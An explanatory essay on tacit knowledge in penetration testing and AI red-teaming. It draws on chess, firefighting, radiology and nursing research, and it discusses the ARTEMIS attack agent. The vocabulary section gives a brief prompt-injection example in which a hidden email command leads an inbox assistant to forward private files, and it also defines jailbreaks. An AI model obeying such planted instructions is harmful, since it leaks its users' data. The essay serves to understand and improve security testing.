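# Tacit expertise in human and automated red-teaming

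## Red-teaming, automated testers and knowledge that is hard to put into words

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its flaws before a hostile attacker does. Skilled people still do much of this work, but in the last few years developers have also built AI systems that plan and carry out attacks on their own. Whether these systems find the flaws an experienced person would find depends partly on what that person knows, which is hard to find out by asking.

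A researcher at Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes in which outside hackers test organisations' systems, has worked with more than 200 hackers and keeps hearing the same account of how they start: "I used the application and I kind of knew where to look." When the researcher presses them on how they knew, they struggle to explain. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ARTEMIS, an AI system, on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, by contrast, scans the network and immediately starts a sub-agent in the background to probe each noteworthy target it finds. It also keeps a task list and notes.

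The contrast between the agent and human testers is easy to exaggerate. Lin and colleagues observed that people go through much the same loop as the agent (scan, target, probe, exploit, repeat), and all ten of their human testers began by scanning. The agent's written task list also doesn't explain why its language model treated one result as noteworthy and another as noise. The clearer difference is that the agent can pursue several leads at once, while a person has to choose among them, and the hackers cannot explain how they choose.

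### From computer security to AI models

The term "red team" goes back at least to the US military of the 1960s. According to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the red team represented the Soviet Union and the blue team the United States. Computer security kept the names. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces a government definition from a 2022 document of the Committee on National Security Systems, which describes a red team as an authorised group that imitates a likely adversary's attack on an organisation to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders.

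Red-teaming in the broad sense is any authorised attack made to find flaws, but practitioners often use the word more narrowly. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve security professionals, who used it to mean a covert operation in which three or four people spend thirty days or more on a definite mission, such as reaching a company's source code. They distinguished it from a penetration test, a time-limited authorised attack on a computer system or network that ends in a report of the findings. One or two people typically spend five to ten days on a penetration test. The exercise on the university network was a short one, in which each participating professional had about ten hours and submitted a write-up of every weakness they found.

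AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" and broadened its meaning. NIST's (2025) glossary of attacks on machine learning defines AI red-teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and possible misuse. Including these changes the tester's job, which in software is to locate bugs. For example, one weakness on the university network was a mail server that let anyone send properly signed email without logging in. The server either accepts such mail or does not, so a second tester can repeat the check, and an administrator can fix the setting and check again.

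Someone must judge which of a language model's behaviours are flaws. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. Testers found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Checking the model against a list of known bugs would not reveal a fault like this, so a person has to hear the reply and decide that it is a problem.

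Software testing also requires judgement, mostly about how much a flaw matters. Lin and colleagues call the assessment of a penetration test inherently subjective, and they had to devise a score to rank their testers, giving a critical flaw eight points for seriousness and an informational one a single point. Testing a model often requires judgement earlier, to decide whether there is a flaw at all.

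This may be one reason why AI red-teaming has no settled form. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, mostly by companies, along with the research literature, and found no consensus on its scope, its structure or how to assess it. Some exercises had a specific target, such as risks to national security. In more of them, testers were told to look for "harmful" behaviour in general, in the hope of a more varied search. But testers short of time sometimes kept returning to areas where harmful output was easy to get, and left others alone.

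### The vocabulary of attacks and tests

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. A person who coaxes a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon has jailbroken it. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads, such as an email or web page, that makes the model act against its user's wishes. An assistant asked to summarise an inbox might read a message containing a hidden command and forward private files to a stranger. NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly and calls this the indirect form. In NIST's glossary, the jailbreaker has "query access", which means sending inputs straight to the model, while the person who sent the email has "resource control", which means controlling something the model will later read.

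A threat model specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. In one possible threat model for the inbox, the attacker can send one email, cannot see the assistant's replies, and succeeds if any private file leaves the account. If the attacker could send a hundred emails or see the replies, the same assistant would face a different test. Results obtained under different threat models are hard to compare, even for the same AI model.

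In the simpler form of automated red-teaming that Ahmad and colleagues describe, a model or a template generates large numbers of test inputs, and a classifier may grade the outputs. A more advanced form is the automated red-teaming agent, an AI system that devises attacks, tries them, reads the results and tries again without a person choosing each step. One such agent, ARTEMIS, runs on general-purpose language models inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, sub-agents and a work plan. The ARTEMIS scaffold has a supervisor that assigns tasks, sub-agents that carry them out, and a module that checks whether each supposed flaw is relevant and reproducible before submitting it.

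Most studies of attacks on models summarize their findings with an attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack works. These two rates can differ enormously. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of twenty scenarios, and succeeds exactly once in ten of them and never in the other ten. The rate per attempt is 10 out of 200, or 5%, while the rate per scenario is 10 out of 20, or 50%. A company worried about a persistent attacker should care more about the rate per scenario. Readers can't learn much from a reported percentage without knowing which rate it is.

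Somebody also has to decide which attempts worked. When there are thousands of them, researchers commonly use a judge model, which decides automatically whether each attack succeeded, for example by checking whether the reply contains the forbidden instructions. The test then misses any successful attack that the judge fails to recognise. Feffer and colleagues note that researchers have trained classifiers of this sort on existing collections of offensive dialogue, which cover only certain types of offence. A classifier trained this way may count an attack as a failure when the reply is offensive in some other way.

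### Knowing more than one can tell

The hackers' difficulty in explaining themselves is an example of a problem philosophers have studied since the mid-twentieth century. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. His best-known statement of the idea is that we can know more than we can tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) uses cycling as an example. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but cannot say how, and can keep cycling even with an entirely wrong theory of how it works.

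Polanyi explained this by separating two ways of knowing a thing. We can attend to it, or we can rely on it while attending to something else. A doctor attends to the disease and relies on many small signs. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the friend and relies on facial features they could describe only in terms that would fit millions of other people. We can report what we attend to, but we know what we rely on mainly through what it contributes to the whole. Turning our attention to it spoils the performance, as when a player looks at the bat and misses the ball.

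He also had some experimental support. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but when the psychologists questioned them, they picked out the wrong ones. Interviews with hackers may have the same problem, since an expert can sincerely give a mistaken explanation of a hunch.

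Polanyi thought that what experts cannot tell can still be partly found out. He accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, although he thought such studies were always incomplete. Interviewers can attempt something similar with hackers. The Bugcrowd researcher interviewed 15 recognised experts using the Critical Decision Method, which goes over one real incident several times to draw out the cues and experience behind each decision. A cue is a feature of a situation that an expert has learned to treat as informative.

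How much such interviews can recover depends on why the knowledge is tacit. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins complains of Polanyi's "tendency to mystify" and separates three kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins began by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, and much of what those scientists had failed to write down was what he calls relational tacit knowledge. It goes unstated only because people keep secrets or do not realise that the listener needs to know. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, which for Collins includes the brain. A cyclist, for example, cannot explain how to balance on a bicycle, but in principle scientists could. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society, and Collins thinks nobody can make it explicit by building step by step on what we now understand. He argues that a machine can take over much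 of a master baker's work but cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable.

Collins adds that all three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person who has them, and that they mostly occur together. So when a tester says "I just knew", that isn't enough to tell which kind the tester used.

Red-teaming plausibly involves all of these kinds of tacit knowledge, and some of that knowledge is surely relational. Happe and Cito mention earlier research in which security professionals were reluctant to discuss their techniques with outsiders. One of their own interviewees attributed hunches to "some organ that tingles", but follow-up questions brought out ordinary cues, such as an error message or a feature that programmers often build badly. Knowledge of that sort could go into a manual or an agent's instructions. The ability to spot one odd response in a long list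 looks more like somatic knowledge, which is acquired through repetition and is hard, but not impossible, to analyze.

Collective knowledge probably matters most when the target is an AI model. A tester needs to know how people in different countries live and talk to see that a reply is insulting in one country and harmless in another. OpenAI brings in outside testers partly because they know regional politics and culture. Collective knowledge is also useful in network attacks. The red teams in Happe and Cito's interviews worked out how a company runs and then disguised their attacks as its normal traffic. Whether an AI system can acquire such knowledge from a society's writings, without living in that society, is disputed.

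### Four parts of the skill

"Knowing where to look" is too broad to test because it covers at least four abilities, and a person or an agent could be good at one and poor at another.

Recognising means seeing that a situation is of a familiar kind. A former programmer looks at a login page and knows the mistake behind it because they once made it themselves. Noticing anomalies is different because it depends on an expectation that fails. Happe and Cito describe a tester who sends a request that should return "access denied" and receives data instead. The tester can be surprised only because they already have a frame, a working explanation of how the application behaves that they use to make sense of what they observe.

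Testers also have to decide where to search and when to give up. A tester with ten hours and 8,000 machines will leave most of the network unexamined, and choosing what to skip matters as much as any technique. Finally, testers have to judge which findings matter. On a network, this means telling a serious weakness from a trivial one. With an AI model, it may mean deciding whether a strange reply is a flaw at all.

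A total count of flaws found does not distinguish between these abilities. An agent that reports few serious flaws may have failed to recognise them, recognised them but ranked them low, or never reached the right machine, and each failure would call for a different remedy. Polanyi would have had reservations about testing the abilities separately. He held that nobody acquires a skill just by learning its fragments, because they must also learn the knack of coordinating them. An agent could therefore pass all four tests and still fail on a real target.

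Many people in the field have believed that humans are better at some or all of this. Votipka (2020), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, expected human intelligence to remain necessary for finding software vulnerabilities "for the foreseeable future". Several of Happe and Cito's interviewees said that a fully automated tool could not replace a penetration tester. Both judgements predate agents like ARTEMIS. More recently, YesWeHack, a company whose business depends on human hackers, quoted Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that people can sense when a path will not be fruitful, whereas language models have no notion of changing direction. Adkins was drawing on Google's own vulnerability research, but she made the remark on a podcast and gave no figures.

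The testers' confidence in themselves may also be misplaced. Happe and Cito point out that people who search where their intuition leads will find flaws there, but may never learn about the many flaws in places they habitually ignore. The human advantage over agents is disputed, and in studies that gave both the same targets, people did better in some and agents in others.

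## How experts recognise a familiar situation

Much of what psychologists know about expert recognition comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared the thinking of masters and weaker players and found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. According to Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973), masters perhaps considered fewer moves, but they considered good ones, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad moves.

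### Chess positions and chunks

De Groot found a large difference in memory between chess masters and weaker players. He showed players a position from a real game for five seconds or less and asked them to rebuild it. Masters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares, while players below master level scored much lower. When the pieces were placed at random, the masters did no better than anyone else, so they did not simply have better memories.

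Chase and Simon repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After five seconds with a middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. On random boards skill made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner did on real positions. Their master scored lower than de Groot's, probably because some positions came from weaker players' games or from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that some looked "unreasonable". On nine positions from master games, none in mid-exchange, he got 81% of the pieces right, compared with 49% for the club player and 33% for the beginner.

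Chase and Simon's explanation starts from the fact that short-term memory holds only about five items. An item can be a group of pieces, though, and a master sees five pieces in a familiar arrangement as one group, which psychologists call a chunk, while a beginner sees them separately. Five chunks of four or five pieces each include most of the pieces on a middle-game board. A random board contains few familiar arrangements, so almost every piece is a separate item.

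Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the pauses between placements to find where one chunk ended and the next began. They also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, and noted each glance back at it. Pieces that a player placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, so Chase and Simon treated any longer pause in the memory task as a boundary between chunks.

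Chase and Simon tested only three players, and later work changed some of the details. Psychologists who pooled the published experiments found that, except in Chase and Simon's study, strong players remembered slightly more of a random board than weak ones. This fits the chunk explanation quite well, because a master is commonly estimated to have stored some 50,000 chunks, and a few of them will turn up on a random board by chance. Later experiments also suggest that masters use fewer and larger chunks than Chase and Simon thought, usually no more than three at a time, with up to 15 pieces in a chunk.

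The memory experiments tested only how well players remembered positions, not how they chose moves. Chase and Simon also suggested that recognising the chunks brings good moves to mind. On this view, years of practice turn slow, deliberate reasoning into fast perception, which the player probably cannot observe or describe. That would explain why a master can begin with good moves without being able to say where they came from.

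### Decisions at the scene of a fire

The psychologist Gary Klein began his study of how people choose under pressure by interviewing a fire chief. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the chief warned Klein that the interview would be short, because "I don't make decisions." He said he just followed protocol.

Other commanders gave similar accounts. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points, moments at which the officer could have done something else. The officers made 132 of these decisions in under a minute. At 127 of the 156 points (81%), the officer recognised the situation as typical and took the usual action for it. The officers compared options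 in fewer than 12% of cases, and in the rest they had to invent a response. The researchers had expected them to compare two options at a time, which they had thought a radical idea.

The recognition-primed decision model came from these interviews. In this model, the commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, the materials of the building and the feel of the roof, and matches them to a prototype, a general picture of one kind of fire formed from many earlier ones. Individual fires seem to merge in memory. The researchers asked specifically about past incidents, but found only three decisions in which the commander had recalled one. In one of these, an officer saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

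Recognising the type of fire also gives the commander goals and expectancies. Firefighters normally put out a chemical fire with foam, but at one chemical plant the commander saw that nearby tanks might explode, so his first goal was to cool them. He used water, watched the steam and heat waves coming off the tanks until he judged the tanks cool enough, and then switched to foam. An expectancy is a prediction about what should happen next. If a hose is hitting the heart of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. If it stays dark, the commander has reason to doubt his reading of the fire.

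The match also brings a typical action to mind, followed by others if they are needed. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first action. If he expects it to work, he does it. If it would nearly work, he adjusts it, and otherwise he moves on to the next. One commander arrived at a motorway bridge where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign. He thought first of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He pictured his crew turning her over and realised that this would endanger everyone. He rejected a second standard device, a strap, for the same reason, and could find no simple way of adapting it. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. All this took less than a minute, and he considered each option in turn without comparing it with another.

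The rescue also shows the drawback of taking the first option that seems good enough. The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope tied to her wrists. He hadn't thought of it because firefighters no longer considered rope a main rescue tool.

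In *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a short summary on his website, Gary Klein writes that the model's most critical claim is that experience can make the first option a person considers a plausible one. The fireground study supports this only in part. It examined how commanders decided and deliberately did not assess whether they decided well. Its evidence consists of the commanders' memories, and the researchers did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

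The 81% also depends on what counts as a decision. The commanders usually couldn't name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers sometimes suggested alternatives, including some that only a foolish novice would try. If the count included only moments when the commander felt he had a choice, comparisons would make up a larger share of it. But the interviewers looked first for signs of deliberate comparison, and they chose hard cases, where one would expect more of it. Klein and colleagues offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

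Their most useful observation for red-teaming may be that a rule helps only people who can recognise when it applies. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is sound advice, but it takes skill to know that the roof is about to collapse. One officer climbed onto a factory roof to check a report that it felt spongy, because all roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters. He could tell a spongy roof from a solid one because he had walked on both. Instructions for a penetration tester or an automated agent can have the same gap. For example, "Investigate anything that looks badly built" helps only a tester who can already tell what is badly built.

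### What radiologists see in half a second

In radiology, researchers can test whether a feeling of recognition is correct by checking a first impression against the patient's later diagnosis. Interviews cannot provide this check. *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in 'Blink of an Eye'* (2016), an article in the Boston hospital newsletter BWH Bulletin, reports that radiologists often have "hunches" when they first see a mammogram.

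In *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues tested such hunches in four experiments with 49 specialists, who typically read more than 7,000 cases a year. Each specialist saw an image for half a second, followed by an outline of the breast or, in one experiment, a patch of visual noise. They rated how abnormal the image was from 0 to 100 and, in three of the experiments, clicked on the most likely location of the abnormality. The researchers included only subtle cancers.

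The researchers measured sensitivity with a statistic called d′ (d-prime), which compares how often a reader flags abnormal images with how often the reader wrongly flags normal ones. Each rate is converted to a position on the normal curve, and d′ is the distance between the two positions, so guessing gives zero. For single breasts the radiologists scored 1.16, which is what an unbiased reader would get by flagging about 72% of the abnormal images and 28% of the normal ones. Yet when they clicked on where they thought the abnormality was, they were no more accurate than chance.

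More surprisingly, the radiologists scored 0.59 on images of the healthy breast of women with cancer in the other. They also did slightly better than chance on small patches of tissue that contained no tumour. Evans and colleagues concluded that the radiologists were responding to something in the overall texture of the tissue. The researchers checked whether this was simply breast density, a known risk factor, and found no sign that it was.

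A d′ of 1.16 is far too low for diagnosis. Of every 1,000 women screened, about three have breast cancer, and a radiologist who relied on the glimpse alone would catch about two of them and call back roughly 280 healthy women. An impression this weak could still help decide which images to examine longer.

Researchers disagree about whether the first glance also helps a radiologist decide where to look. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine proposed earlier that it guides the eyes towards the suspicious area. Evans and colleagues think it may only warn the radiologist that something is wrong, and so prompt a more thorough search. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, challenged this second view. They showed 12 experienced readers 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single distinct mass, for either a quarter of a second or a full second. After a quarter of a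 second, readers who had correctly reported a mass clicked exactly on it about 35% of the time in fatty breasts, where masses stand out, and 11% in dense ones, compared with 4.4% by chance. Many of the misses were close to the mass, and lucky guesses could account for most cases where a reader seemed to detect a mass without knowing where it was.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Carrigan and colleagues used only distinct masses, while many of the abnormalities in the earlier work were tissue distortions with no clear edge. Their objection is still reasonable, since failing to find that radiologists can locate a tumour does not prove that they can't. However, it does not explain the results for healthy breasts, which had no tumour to locate.

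Both kinds of impression probably exist. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, illustrate the difference with everyday scenes. Someone who glances at a kitchen can guess where the toaster is, whereas someone who glances at a shelf of textbooks can tell that it is unlikely to hold a romance novel but not where to find a particular book. A hacker's sense of "where to look" could likewise be either kind. A hacker who feels that the flaw is in the password-reset page has a short list of places to try, while one who feels that the whole application is shoddy has only a reason to keep searching.

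First impressions also vary widely between people and from one day to another. Brennan and colleagues tested 23 readers and calculated how often each would rate a mammogram with cancer as more abnormal than a normal one. The readers ranged from 65% to 92%, compared with 50% for guessing. For mammograms taken before any sign of the later cancer was visible, the typical figure was only about 56%.

In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) showed 39 readers the same 160 images twice, at least a month apart. Only 13 readers' first impressions were consistent enough to meet the usual minimum standard for research, and none reached the level that counts as good. Agreement between readers was even lower. The researchers warn in particular that the absence of a bad feeling is not a reliable sign that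 an image is normal.

### How people learn to recognise, and when it fails

*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that untrained people performed at chance even with unlimited time. Radiologists could predict future cancer only weakly, but they did about as well after half a second as after a long look.

*Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) tested the obvious explanation for this skill, that it comes from practice on many varied cases with feedback. Fifteen people with no medical training each completed nine sessions of 720 mammograms. After each image, they learned whether it was normal or abnormal, but not what to look for. Their average sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.27 to 0.38, an increase that could have been chance, and fell to 0.26 a week later. Nine of the fifteen improved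 clearly, but they too had lost most of the gain after a week.

More than 6,000 images with feedback were therefore not nearly enough to make an expert. The skill also seems to need regular practice, since Raat and colleagues note that radiologists' success with brief glimpses correlates with the number of cases they read each year, not with their years of experience. Learning what normal cases look like may matter too. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* describes 20 novices who, after brief training on microscope images of tissue, could spot abnormal ones in half a second at rates above chance. Parts of this ability were related to how quickly they had learned what normal tissue looks like.

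Recognition can fail because nothing in memory matches the situation, though this kind of failure is at least obvious to the person it happens to. Three of the 32 fireground incidents were stages of one enormous fire at an oil pumping station, unlike anything the local fire chiefs had seen. They recognised a typical situation at only 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. One commander said, "our heads were like stone." The chiefs argued over what to do, stopped fighting the fire for a day to plan, and finally brought in consultants who had experience of fires that size and saw at once what was needed.

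A false match is harder to detect, because a new situation that resembles an old one can feel just as familiar. At a plastics factory, a commander saw smoke coming from the front of a small building and took it for a simple fire. He did not know that the building had a much larger wing behind the part he could see, where the main fire was burning. When a captain on the roof reported that the fire was getting out of hand, the commander gave this little weight. He reconsidered only after the captain climbed down and repeated the report in person.

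A security tester can make the same mistake. A login page may look just like one the tester has broken into many times, but run on different software with different weaknesses. The tester would then work from a short list of places to look that was meant for the other system, and feel as sure of it as ever.

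## How experts notice that something is wrong, and what they miss

A tester who has mistaken one login page for another can still recover if they notice the page doing something unexpected. In the recognition-primed decision model, people form expectations when they recognise a situation, but the model explains less about what they do when an expectation fails.

### Frames and failed expectations

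*FOCUS*, a report for the US Army by Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), presents the data/frame model of how experts notice that something is wrong. People build a frame, or working explanation, from what they observe, and the frame affects which facts they look for and how they interpret them. Psychologists call this process sensemaking.

The tester who expected "access denied" but received data, such as another customer's invoice, started with the frame that the application checks every user's permissions. The tester could preserve this frame by explaining the result away, perhaps by supposing that the test account has administrator rights. The tester could also repair the frame by supposing that the application checks permissions everywhere except on invoices, or replace it with the idea that the application never checks permissions and only hides the links. The model also includes questioning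 a frame, comparing it with other frames, and searching for a new one when none fits.

Any of these responses could be correct, since test accounts do sometimes have the wrong rights. The model labels the options but doesn't predict which one a person will choose, and Sieck and colleagues accept that its parts need to be specified more precisely.

### The nurse and the trainee

Crandall and Calderwood interviewed 19 neonatal intensive care nurses. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter later used such interviews to turn the nurses' "intuition" into concrete warning signs. Klein, Pliske and colleagues retell one of the cases in *Problem detection* (2004). An experienced nurse was supervising a trainee who had almost finished her orientation. The nurse walked past an incubator and saw that the baby's colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly was slightly rounded. The chart showed an unstable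 temperature, and the baby's heel was still bleeding from a blood test several minutes earlier. The trainee said the baby seemed sleepy. The nurse fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics immediately. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The trainee had seen the temperature fall at four readings and had turned up the incubator's heat each time. She thought the baby was getting cold, while the experienced nurse thought it was getting ill. According to Klein and colleagues, the trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin. But she had no mental picture of sepsis that connected the baby's skin, temperature and sleepiness. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, describes the same difficulty with a dangerous bowel disease, whose early signs may mean little separately but suggest trouble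 together.

Klein and colleagues used cases like this to criticise an earlier theory by D. A. Cowan, in which small discrepancies between what people want and what they see add up until they pass a threshold. They argued that the hard part is seeing something as a discrepancy at all, and that people compare what they see with what they expect more than with what they want. The experienced nurse was worried at first glance, which is why she looked at the chart.

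An expert can also notice that something is missing. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US naval commander received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew, but noticed that no other ship in the area was reporting a missile, although they should all have detected one. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, kept up his defences and turned his attention elsewhere. There was no missile. In a penetration test, the missing event might be an account lockout after many wrong passwords.

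Another nurse's case suggests that explaining evidence away is not always a mistake. A large newborn was pale, sweating and shaking, which suggested low blood sugar, but a bedside test gave a reading above the danger level of 45. The nurse repeated the test several times, blaming the test strips or her own technique, then asked a visiting laboratory worker to run a proper test, which gave a reading of 25. She had kept to her first idea despite repeated contrary evidence, and she was right. If the baby had been healthy, the same behaviour would have looked stubborn, although she did look for a better test.

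All this evidence shows that experts have hunches, but not how often the hunches are wrong. Klein and colleagues drew on more than 1,000 accounts of incidents, mostly from interviews about difficult cases, but they selected the revealing ones, did not count how often anything happened, and offered their results as hypotheses. Nurses are also more likely to remember a baby they saved than the babies they worried about needlessly. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a systematic review, has the same problem. It found 11 papers describing senior nurses' use of intuition to recognise that a patient was deteriorating, which the reviewers considered especially important when vital signs were normal.

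### How surprising is a slow login page?

Suppose a login page consistently takes slightly longer to reject a wrong password for a real username than for an invented one. One possible reason is that the server checks the password only if the account exists. The delay is a flaw because it lets an outsider work out who has an account.

Information theory measures the surprise of an event in bits, as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the observer gave it beforehand. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. The same delay can therefore surprise an expert more than a novice. An expert who assumes that the login page is soundly built might give the delay a 1% chance, so seeing it brings −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits of surprise. A novice who doesn't know how login pages behave might give it a 50% chance, so seeing it brings only 1 bit.

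The measure also works for events that don't happen. If the commander thought there was a 95% chance of hearing from other ships after a real launch, their silence had a 5% chance if the launch was real, and so carried about 4.3 bits. A passenger who never expected to hear from them would have found the silence unremarkable.

The formula does not measure whether a surprise matters. The expert might also have given a 1% chance to the company changing its logo overnight. A new logo would then have the same surprise, 6.6 bits, though it has nothing to do with security.

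To tell the two cases apart, the expert also needs to estimate how likely the observation would be if the page did leak usernames. Suppose this probability is 80% for the delay. The delay is then 80 times as likely on a leaky page as on a sound one. If the expert had put the odds of a leak at 1 to 20 beforehand, they become 80 to 20, or an 80% chance. The new logo is equally likely on both kinds of page, so seeing it doesn't change the odds.

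The same arithmetic shows how a nurse can combine weak signs, none of which would justify calling a doctor on its own. If each of four signs is twice as common in infected babies as in healthy ones, and the signs are independent, all four together are 16 times as common. Real symptoms are rarely independent, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Even with the second probability, the calculation leaves out how serious the flaw is, and a list of valid usernames is usually a minor finding. It also starts from an event that someone has already noticed. A tester can't notice a delay of a few thousandths of a second without timing the page, so a novice who never thinks to time it won't be surprised. Klein and colleagues make a similar objection to Cowan, that people often see a discrepancy only when they are already partly prepared for it.

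### Gorillas in scans and fingerprints

People who are concentrating on one thing can miss something unexpected in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviews the best-known study of it in radiology. Researchers asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty of the 24 missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

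All 25 people without medical training also missed the gorilla, and they were worse at finding nodules. So few people in either group saw the gorilla that the study is weak evidence about whether training helps or hurts people's ability to notice it.

Hults and colleagues also review a more worrying study, in which many radiologists missed abnormalities that, unlike a gorilla, they need to find. Fifty radiologists looked for lung nodules in a series of chest scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. More experienced radiologists did no better. The mass may have been easier to miss because it lay outside the chest wall and the radiologists were searching inside it.

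The best evidence that expertise can cause such misses comes from a study of fingerprint comparison. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 professional analysts and 40 novices to judge whether pairs of prints matched. In the last pair, half of each group saw a print with a small gorilla near its edge, and the other half saw one with a gorilla covering nearly the whole print. Six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed the small gorilla, a difference that could easily be chance. Only two of 20 analysts noticed the large one, compared with nine of 20 novices, although the analysts spent about twice as long on that pair.

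The analysts also judged 93% of pairs correctly, against 69% for the novices, and never declared a match between prints from different people. Robson and Tangen think the two results have the same cause. They had drawn the large gorilla as thickened ridges. Ridges thicken whenever a finger presses harder, so analysts learn to ignore differences in thickness.

This result is not very secure. The study had 20 people in each group, and its count included those who mentioned the gorilla only after a prompt. The difference is no longer statistically significant when counting only people who noticed it during the task. The analysts were also about twice as old as the novices on average, and older people may miss more unexpected objects, although age alone should have produced a similar gap for the small gorilla.

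Experience can also help people notice things. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Expertise therefore seems to make people better at detecting what they have learned is important, such as a gun for a police officer, and worse at detecting what they have learned is irrelevant, such as ridge thickness for a fingerprint analyst. So security testers may miss a flaw in something they have learned to ignore.

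### When a good idea hides a better one

Experts can also miss something because they have already found an answer. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with water-jug puzzles. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. Luchins gave people five puzzles that the same method solved, then two that also had a shorter solution. More than 80% missed the shorter solution. He then set a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five puzzles. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

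In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested whether the effect also occurs in experts. They showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a well-known five-move sequence, the smothered mate, in which the king's own pieces block its escape. The other took three moves but was less familiar. All the players quickly found the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Half of the international masters found the three-move mate, compared with 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters, the weakest group. The researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had missed the shorter solution found it.

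To measure the effect, the researchers gave the altered position to weaker players. Of those rated about 600 points below the international masters, 63% solved it. The familiar solution had therefore lowered the international masters' performance to roughly that of players they would almost never lose to.

Eye tracking suggested why. Another group of candidate masters said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. A security tester could likewise sincerely report having looked everywhere when they had not.

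Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet conclude in *Inflexibility of Experts* that stronger chess players are less prone to this effect. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that the effect also depends on how good the familiar move is. When that move was good but not the best, eight of 17 experts and eight of 17 novices chose it. When it was a blunder, no expert chose it. Experts seem to be at risk mainly when their first idea works. Similarly, a penetration tester who finds one real way into a system may overlook a more serious flaw.

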